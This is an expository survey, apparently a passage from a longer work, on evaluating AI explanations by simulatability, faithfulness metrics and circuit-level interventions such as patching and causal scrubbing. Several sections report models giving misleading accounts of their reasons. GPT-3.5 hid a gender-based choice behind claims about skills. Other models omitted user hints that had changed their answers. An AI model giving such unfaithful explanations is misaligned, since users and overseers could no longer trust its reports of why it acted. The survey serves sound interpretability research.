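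KL = y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

This measure is 0 for a perfect prediction and grows with the difference between the two probabilities. The researchers averaged it over the test questions for two small open models.

| Explanation given to GPT-4 | Flan-Alpaca (3B) | Vicuna (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own stated reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
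| Most important words, by attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Most important words, by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably beat the control without explanations. This was probably not because the observer, GPT-4, was unable to use explanations. When Mills and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple formula that added up five weighted inputs, a vague description of the formula cut GPT-4's divergence from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. Ten human observers who answered a sample of the questions gave the same overall result as GPT-4, although some explanations helped them predict hiring decisions.

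### Better results from newer models

Mayne and colleagues found that explanations helped observers predict the answers of all 18 models they tested, from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They used seven public datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. They turned each record into a short description and a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model answered a question and explained its answer, and five observers then predicted its answer about a similar record. The two records differed in at most two features, except in the moral dilemmas, which needed a different procedure. The study used 7,000 pairs of records and averaged the results over the observers.

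Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The table's last column shows the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call "highly misleading", meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
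| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.2 gave a highly misleading explanation in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that when the numbers are equal it follows a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

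The "highly misleading" figures, about 5% to 15% across models, include cases in which the observers would have been wrong without the explanation, so they don't measure how often an explanation caused the error. Some wrong predictions also occur because models answer the same question differently on different runs. Even an observer that always knew Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The model's actual NSG was 35.6%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

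Several differences in design could explain why this study found a benefit and ALMANACS did not. The ALMANACS observer had ten examples of the model's behaviour, while Mayne and colleagues' observers had one, so an explanation had less to add in ALMANACS. The new questions in Mayne and colleagues' study were also closer to the explained ones, and NSG fell when more features were allowed to differ. Subject matter seems to affect the results too. ALMANACS included many ethical questions, and in the later study NSG averaged 42.8% on diabetes but 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where six of the 18 models had significantly negative scores.

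The later models were also more capable, but size can't be the whole reason. The smallest, Qwen 3 0.6B, has fewer parameters than either ALMANACS model, and its explanations still helped. Nobody has run both designs on the same models, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

### Reasoning, quotations and fluent summaries

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared explanations that a model writes itself with attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most affected its answer. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passage could not answer. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, using 1,204 pairs of questions.

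To find the influential parts of a passage, they altered pieces of the text and observed how the answer changed. They put the results into words in two ways. One was a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation. The other was a rewrite by GPT-4o mini, which was instructed to write one concise, fluent sentence and add nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that the observer predicted exactly.

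| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template quoting the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Template quoting the top sentence and top word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons the model gave after its answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Fluent rewrite of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template quoting the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

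The fluent rewrite was far less useful for predicting the model than the clumsy template that quoted a whole sentence. Hong and Roth conclude that simulatability depends more on the information in an explanation than on its fluency. The comparison may not fully isolate fluency, because a rewriter required to be concise can drop wording that the template keeps. Still, an explanation can become more pleasant to read, and perhaps more plausible, without helping an observer predict the model any better.

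Step-by-step reasoning did best here, but Mayne and colleagues found that for the Qwen 3 models, the explanation written for the user was more useful than the reasoning that preceded the answer. They suggest that the reasoning was harder to use because it was about five times as long. The tasks also differ. Reasoning about a passage often repeats facts from it, which can help with any question about the passage.

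In one of Hong and Roth's examples, an observer had to predict how a model would answer "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" Without an explanation, the observer guessed a date. It was then shown the model's reasoning about an earlier question, which noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. With that information, the observer correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but any careful reader could have found the same fact in the passage.

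### Does a gain show that an explanation is faithful?

Mayne and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and they treat NSG as a measure of faithfulness. Mills and colleagues claim only that a completely faithful explanation that left nothing out would allow accurate predictions, which makes simulatability a necessary condition for being both faithful and complete. An explanation that improves predictions may still be unfaithful. In an earlier paper, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth use simulatability to measure usefulness instead. An explanation can raise the simulatability score in at least three ways without accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

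It can give away the answer. This is easiest when the observer has to predict the very answer that the explanation is about. Hase and colleagues estimated that human-written explanations did so about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Their remedy was to have the observer make an extra prediction from the explanation alone. If that prediction was right, they counted the explanation as leaking. They then calculated the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and took the midpoint:

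LAS = ½ (gain among leaking explanations + gain among non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak, meaning they give away the answer, and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 10 lower it by 5. The ordinary gain is 31 points, and the leakage-adjusted score, which averages the two groups equally, is 15. That is still well above zero, even though the explanations that did not leak made predictions worse. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations: How much do explanations from the teacher aid students?*, doubted for similar reasons that averaging solves the problem, and they withheld explanations at test time, as ALMANACS later did. Mayne and colleagues ask about a different question from the one explained, which also prevents the explanation from simply restating the answer.

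An explanation can still leak information when a test disguises the class labels. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) studied observers that predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. Earlier researchers had replaced the names of the professions with labels like "Class_0" so that the observer could not just classify the biography itself. Poché and colleagues tried an "explanation" that only named the predicted profession, which revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon". It scored higher than every real explanation method they tested, although it contained nothing about how the classifier decides. They recommend including a baseline like this in any test with disguised labels, since a method that cannot beat it may only be revealing what the labels mean.

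The danger grows when developers train models on the score. When Hase and colleagues did this in 2020, they had to penalise explanations that restated the output. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability to train a model's step-by-step reasoning.

A second way an explanation can raise the score is by supplying general knowledge, or anything else that would help with many models. Observers also bring a lot of knowledge of their own. Poché and colleagues chose test cases so that the classifier had got half of them wrong, which means an observer that always gave the correct label would have scored 0.5. On several datasets, observers that knew only the task and the class names scored above 0.7, so they must have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

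In a study by Poché and colleagues, explanations sometimes added little, whatever they contained. For biographies of dentists, one method offered the sensible concept "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another offered "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Yet both methods averaged 0.712 on a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons. A low gain may therefore mean that the observer ignored the explanations, rather than that they were uninformative. The observers were small models that did not reason before answering, and stronger ones might behave differently. Because the gains were clearest on a hard task, telling apart similar emotions, Poché and colleagues recommend using difficult or unfamiliar tasks and adding test cases that the model gets wrong.

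The observers in Mayne and colleagues' study erred differently, by expecting the model's answers to change too often. When a model's answer stayed the same from one question to the next, the observer gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one. Any text that argued firmly for the original answer might have produced part of this reduction. The two strongest observers made this mistake less often and gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

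Swapping explanations between models is the most direct way to control for help that isn't specific to the model being explained. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
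| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation improved predictions more than another model's did in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the advantage was only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained with another model's explanation. Hong and Roth found a larger difference for step-by-step reasoning. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of its own answers and an average of 18.2 to predictions of the other models' answers. The part that transfers can't be evidence that a model has reported on its own computation, though it may still be true, since two models may weigh the same facts in the same way.

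The third way is to describe a real pattern in the model's answers but give the wrong reason for it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier work on GPT-3.5. The model compared a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited skills and age but never gender. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

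Suppose an observer reads that the model preferred the younger candidate for her problem-solving skills, when it actually chose her because she was a woman. The explanation would still predict the model's choices well as long as the candidate with those skills was always a woman. As with the labels "doctor" and "male", the observer can discover the error only from a case that separates the two reasons. A deliberate swap always produces such a case, while changing one or two features at random only sometimes does.

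Luo and colleagues tested explanations in cases where they knew the hidden reason for the model's answer. They added a hint to factual questions, such as a remark that the user liked one of the options, and kept the questions where the hint changed the model's answer. Most explanations did not mention the hint. NSG was −8% for Qwen3.5 9B and −19% for Gemma 4 12B, although only Gemma's figure was clearly below zero. So a simulatability test can detect false reasons if they lead to wrong predictions on the questions it includes, but it can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same answers.

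### When measures of faithfulness disagree

Luo and colleagues also scored the same models on two other measures of faithfulness. Hint verbalisation is the share of hint-driven answers whose explanations mention the hint, with a correction for answers that change by chance. Causal concept faithfulness is the correlation between how much each part of the question affects the answer and how often explanations credit it. The researchers then rescored the models after telling them to ignore any opinion the user had expressed.

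| Measure | Qwen3.5 9B, before | Qwen3.5 9B, after | Gemma 4 12B, before | Gemma 4 12B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint verbalisation | 0.225 | 0.019 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
| Causal concept faithfulness | 0.274 | 0.475 | 0.335 | 0.574 |
| NSG | −0.083 | −0.025 | −0.190 | 0.083 |

The instruction lowered both models' faithfulness scores on the first measure and raised them on the other two, although the confidence intervals for those two overlap. The scores may have risen because hints influenced fewer answers, so the explanations had less influence to leave out. Hint verbalisation does not capture that improvement because it counts only the answers that hints still changed. A model told to ignore hints may also be less likely to say it used one.

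Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such conflicts can arise even with perfect measurements. They study explanations that give each part of an input an importance score or select the most important parts. In their example, a model gives an input with four features a score of 20. Removing feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and removing feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Three explanations assign different importance to the features, and three standard criteria rank them:

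- Infidelity is the average squared difference between the importance an explanation gives a feature and the real fall in score when that feature is removed. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency is the fall in score when only the explanation's top two features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall in score when those top two features are removed. Higher is better.

| Importance of features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
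|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one criterion. The first gives the exact effect of removing each feature, so its infidelity is zero. But it does worst on sufficiency because the features interact. Feature 1 matters most when the other three are present, but features 1 and 2 on their own produce a score of only 1. Removing either feature 3 or feature 4 has a small effect, but removing both lowers the score by 19 points.

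Shanklin and colleagues write all such criteria in one form:

Faithfulness = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

ν determines which altered inputs to compare with the original, ℓ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison ω, and 𝒜 combines the results, usually by averaging them but sometimes by computing a correlation. Eight published criteria can be rewritten in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, for example, differ in ν and ℓ. Sufficiency keeps only the selected features and rewards a high score, while comprehensiveness removes them and rewards a large fall in the score.

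Simulatability is outside this scheme because it adds an observer, but people who design simulatability tests face similar choices. They must decide how far the new question may differ from the old one, what counts as a correct prediction, and whether to normalise the gain from the explanation. Normalising alone reversed the order of the two Gemini models.

Shanklin and colleagues think more accurate measurement won't settle these disagreements, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. An explanation that lists two features might mean that the model's answer depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. Which reading is right depends on what the explanation is used for.

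They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment adds 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. One method proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo would assign 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payment and the enquiries. If the record of credit use were wrong, correcting it would lower the score by 4 points, more than correcting either listed item, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

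## How is a claimed mechanism tested by intervention?

Researchers can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same answers by looking only at questions and answers, but they can tell them apart by changing activations inside the network. If an explanation of the mechanism is true, changing the parts in its circuit should alter the output as predicted, and changing the other parts should have little effect.

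### Ablation and patching in a small network

Suppose the network that sorts a town hall's letters scores each letter and sends it to the tax office if the score is above 3. Every letter starts with 1 point. One unit has an activation of 1 if the letter contains a slash between two digits, which adds 3 points. Another has an activation of 1 if the letter contains the word "tax", which adds 1 point. A third unit responds to greetings but has no effect on the score.

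| Letter | Slash unit | "Tax" unit | Score | Sent to tax office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tax letter with reference 24/117 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 2. Tax letter without a number | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 3. Library notice about loan 88/204 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| 4. Library notice without a number | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |

Ablation means overwriting an activation to remove the information it carries. An experimenter runs the network on letter 1, sets the slash unit to 0 and lets the rest of the computation continue. The score falls from 5 to 2, so the letter no longer goes to the tax office. Ablating the "tax" unit lowers the score only to 4, so the letter still goes to the tax office.

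Zero is an arbitrary value that a real unit might never produce, so activation patching uses a value from another input instead. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as three runs. In the clean run, the network processes the original input and the experimenter saves its activations. In the corrupt run, it processes a similar input, such as letter 4, that lacks the relevant information. In the third run, the experimenter repeats one of the first two with an activation from the other. Putting letter 4's slash activation into the run on letter 1 lowers the score from 5 to 2, which shows that the unit is necessary for the decision. Putting letter 1's slash activation into the run on letter 4 raises the score from 1 to 4, which shows that the unit is sufficient to redirect the letter.

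To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its parts and replace everything else. The usual score is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit recovers. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, write it as:

Recovery = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance, N is the full network, C is the network with everything outside the circuit replaced, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. Suppose the proposed circuit is the slash unit alone, and the replacements come from letter 4. On letter 1, m(N) is 5, m(C) is 4 and m(∅) is 1, so recovery is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 75%.

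Some researchers leave out the baseline and divide m(C) by m(N), which gives 80%. Others count how often the circuit makes the same decision as the full network, which gives 100% because the slash unit determines all four decisions.

### What recovery misses

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied real example, a circuit in GPT-2 small. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which are parts that move information between token positions. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. Others use this to steer attention away from "John", and the "name mover" heads then copy the remaining name to the output.

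Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The full model averaged 3.56. To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences containing three different names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance.

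A circuit can recover all of a model's performance and still omit parts that the model uses. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that runs two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and succeeds if either one does. C₁ alone recovers 100% of the performance, but an explanation that mentions only C₁ leaves out half of the mechanism.

They therefore added a test of completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same parts from both. If F is average performance, M is the full model and K is any set of parts in the circuit C, then a complete circuit keeps this difference small for every choice of K:

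Incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, if C and K are both C₁, removing K leaves nothing of the proposed circuit, but the full model still works because it has C₂.

GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These "backup" heads normally do little copying. A circuit could pass the recovery test without them, so Wang and colleagues added eight to theirs.

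Minimality catches the opposite error, a circuit with parts it doesn't need. In the town hall network, adding the greeting unit to the circuit would leave recovery at 75%. But simply removing each part in turn and checking for a fall in performance is too crude. In the model with two parallel circuits, removing a part of C₁ has no effect while C₂ is intact. Wang and colleagues therefore count a part v as necessary if there is some set K whose removal makes v matter:

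Minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

If K is C₂, removing any part of C₁ now destroys the performance, so every part passes.

All the heads in the IOI circuit passed this test, although some changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value. Completeness was harder to establish. The circuit did well when K was a random set of heads or a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, but a search for the worst K produced differences as high as 3.09, almost as large as the model's full logit difference. Most of the sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

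A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the two "negative" heads, which make the correct name less likely. It differed from the full model by only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit, so it was the better explanation on recovery alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed that it was much less complete than the larger circuit.

The tests covered only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the model's other main layers, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in place throughout, and GPT-2 small can't do the task without them. The 87% figure therefore measures how well the 26 heads work with the help of parts that the circuit does not explain.

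Some of the best evidence for the mechanism came from a prediction about new inputs. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, and the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23%. When they inserted a sentence about John instead, the share was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing about the circuit.

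### Causal scrubbing

Recovery tests whether a set of parts is enough to produce a behaviour, but not whether a researcher is right about what those parts do. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test both. A hypothesis specifies what information each part carries, and therefore which activations should be interchangeable. If a unit carries only the answer to a yes/no question, its activation on one input can be swapped for its activation on any other input with the same answer. If a part is irrelevant, its activation can come from any input. The experimenter makes these swaps at random and measures how much of the performance survives:

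Share recovered = (L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

L is the model's average loss, a measure of error. L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled among the inputs, so any match is due to chance.

For the two labels for the slash unit, the loss can be the share of letters for which the decision differs from the original network's. L_model is then 0. Half of the letters go to the tax office, so a decision drawn at random is wrong half of the time and L_random is 0.5.

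The mistaken label, "fires on letters about tax", implies that the unit's activations on letters 1 and 2 are interchangeable, as are those on letters 3 and 4. The experimenter replaces each letter's slash activation with one drawn at random from its pair. Half of the time, letter 1 keeps its activation of 1. Otherwise it gets letter 2's activation of 0 and no longer goes to the tax office. The other letters also get the wrong decision half of the time, so L_scrubbed is 0.5 and the share recovered is (0.5 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5), or 0%.

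The correct label, "fires on a slash between two digits", allows swaps between letters 1 and 3, and between letters 2 and 4. These swaps never change a decision, so the label scores 100%. Adding the claim that the "tax" unit is irrelevant would leave this at 100%, because taking that unit's activation from any other letter never moves a letter's score across the threshold.

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with real ones from other inputs because zeros and averages can trigger backup modules. Suppose a network normally relies on modules 1 and 2 but uses module 3 whenever module 2 outputs zero. Setting module 2's output to zero activates module 3, so performance barely falls and module 2 seems irrelevant. Using an activation from an unrelated input keeps module 2 active but makes it send the wrong information, so performance falls. The full method requires a lot of computation, however,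 because it treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical.

A more basic objection is that an empty hypothesis gets a perfect score. If a researcher claims that the whole model matters and that no activation is interchangeable, there is nothing to swap and performance can't fall. The method therefore shows that an explanation is sufficient without showing that all of it is necessary. Its designers intended it for checking explanations already proposed. They said they would prefer a more specific explanation, other things being equal, but the score doesn't reward specificity.

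Redwood has tried two ways to address this. One is to subtract a penalty for the explanation's size, which Redwood measured by how many dimensions of the model's activations the explanation uses. If the penalty were 5 percentage points per unit in the town hall network, the correct account of the slash unit would score 95% and the claim that all three units matter would score 85%. The scores depend on how large the penalty is and on what it counts, which could instead be parts or bits.

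The other is to let an adversary restore parts that the explanation calls irrelevant. If restoring some of them changes the output substantially, the explanation fails. This catches omitted parts that cancel each other out. Suppose the network had two more units, one adding 2 points for every letter that mentions tax and the other subtracting 2. If an experimenter always swaps them together, they cancel and appear irrelevant. But once all the omitted activations have been replaced with letter 4's, an adversary can restore only the subtracting unit, which lowers letter 1's score from 4 to 2 and changes the decision. The claim that the whole model matters leaves the adversary no parts to restore, so only the size penalty makes it score worse.

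### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and pairs each internal variable with part of the network's activations. The algorithm matches the network if changing a variable has the same effect on the algorithm's output as changing the paired activations has on the network's output.

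The usual test is an interchange intervention, which makes the same swap in the algorithm and the network. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with the schoolbook method of addition. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the "carry" variable is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the experimenter runs the algorithm on 17 + 25 but takes the carry from 30 + 47, it returns 32. The experimenter then runs the network on 17 + 25, replacing the activations mapped to the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the network also answers 32, the two match. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such input pairs for which the two outputs agree.

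This test is demanding because the algorithm's wrong answer is as informative as its right one. A network that had only memorised the sum of 17 and 25 would keep answering 42 after the intervention.

A network may spread a variable across many neurons, so researchers usually transform the activations with a function called the alignment map before making the swap. In distributed alignment search, a popular method, the map is linear and rotates the activation space. Training adjusts the rotation until swapping a few of the new coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts.

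In Mueller and colleagues' addition tests, the best alignments for the carry variable reached 65% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in Gemma 2 2B. For multiple-choice science questions, the variable that holds the answer reached 99% or more in both models. The low figures for addition could mean that the models don't compute a separate carry, or that the search failed to find it. The first possibility would fit Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining an estimate of the sum with the sum's last digit, but that is a different model.

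### How fragile are the scores?

The choice of replacement value alone can determine whether a unit looks essential or dispensable. Setting the slash unit to 0 stops letter 1 from going to the tax office. Setting it to 0.5, its average over the four letters, gives a score of 3.5, and the letter still goes there.

Miller and colleagues list six such choices: what replacement value to use, how finely to divide the network, whether to replace whole parts or single connections, whether to treat token positions separately, whether to remove information or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the network. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

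They then rescored the IOI circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues' method gave 87%. Replacing individual connections at specific token positions, which best matches the hypothesised circuit, gave a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Some other combinations gave scores below 0%. Replacing activations with those from other inputs generally gave lower scores than replacing them with averages.

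A circuit's score can also depend on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts despite the good average, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

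Some of the variation arises because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly, because other researchers compiled it from a program instead of training it. It outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries information about each character's position, and this information is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input leaves the information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential.

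Earlier researchers had judged three automated search methods by whether they found the circuit required under zero ablation, and all three fell short. The searches, however, had replaced activations with ones from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit required under that kind of ablation, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The type of ablation also changes which circuit is required on the IOI task. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the decision to output a name, while under mean ablation it only has to cover how the model chooses between names.

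### Benchmarks and current practice

Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, makes scores comparable by fixing the tasks, the models and the alternative inputs that supply replacement activations. It also replaces the score of a single circuit with an average over many sizes, from 0.1% of the network's connections to all of them. If f(Cₖ) is the recovery of a circuit that keeps a proportion k of the connections, the two main metrics are:

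CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how closely a circuit matches the full model's behaviour, and 0 is the best score. A circuit with a recovery of 150% does well on CPR and badly on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from a competition based on the benchmark, in which circuits from one leading method had a CPR of 3.20 for Gemma 2 on the IOI task. A circuit that favours the right name by over three times the model's margin is leaving out parts that reduce this margin in the model, so CMD is the better guide to whether a circuit describes the whole mechanism.

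A good CMD does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections. For GPT-2 small on the IOI task, exact patching of each connection achieved a CMD of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues also tested the method on a model they had trained to contain a known circuit. On that model, it was worse than random scores at ranking the true connections above the others, scoring 0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect. Because exact patching is slow, they gave it fewer examples than the other methods, which may explain part of the failure. They also note that exact patching measures the effect of replacing each connection separately, which may not predict the effect of replacing many at once.

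Researchers have since begun to report several checks together. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores a circuit in six ways, including whether it works in isolation and whether the search finds it again on resampled data. *MechRL* (2026) trains agents to search for circuits. Because a high recovery score could be an artefact of the reward, the paper also checks whether removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour, whether a random circuit of the same size does worse, and whether the circuit contains the parts that human researchers had identified.

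*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses a single recovery score, selecting the smallest circuit with a recovery of at least 85%. It calculates recovery for each pair of prompts and then averages the results, so a few pairs on which the full model shows little effect could strongly influence which circuit passes.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether such scores at least identify the better of two circuits. They compared circuits of equal size in pretrained language models, scoring each by how closely its output probabilities matched the model's. On most tasks, they counted a circuit as better if it gave the same answer as the model more often on new prompts. Among circuits found by four automated methods, the worse circuit got the better score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

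Part of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a circuit can match the model's probabilities closely on average and still give a different answer when two answers are nearly tied. Geng and colleagues' standard also depends on replacing activations outside the circuit, so it is not an independent measure of the true mechanism. But the kind of replacement made a large difference. In a separate test, they made equal-sized variants of a published circuit for completing a range of years with a later year, and counted a variant as better if it did this more often. The worse variant scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when replacements came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring variant completed the range with a later year about 26 percentage points less often, on average, than the other.

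Geng and colleagues think this happens because the remaining parts receive inputs they would never normally get, so circuits that happen to work with those inputs get better scores. When they restored some of the model's original signals in 100 selected cases where scoring had led to the wrong choice, the choice reversed in 96.

A more easily avoided problem is testing a larger circuit than the one the researcher proposed. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected part, even if the search selected only one. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

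### When several explanations pass

Even a perfect score may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, and they found 85 that reproduced its answers perfectly. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways that were consistent with their activations.

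Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, choosing an algorithm first and then searching for it in the network. XOR has many possible algorithms. One checks that at least one input is true but not both, while another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". They tried two algorithms and found alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy for both, 159 in total. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations but still left more than one.

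One reply is that many different circuits may implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models, 15 from each, for a task in which the model repeats a sequence from earlier in the prompt. The circuits' connections differed depending on how common the tokens were, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the performance. Swapping internal activations between rare and common tokens also left the behaviour intact. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable sets of connections. The same tests did detect a difference in small models they had trained to use two separate mechanisms.

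This reply works for lists of parts, but it doesn't explain how two different algorithms can both match one network. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation only needs to predict the network's behaviour and let people control it. Physicists similarly accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. For people who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that cover every state of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because many competitors are almost equally simple.

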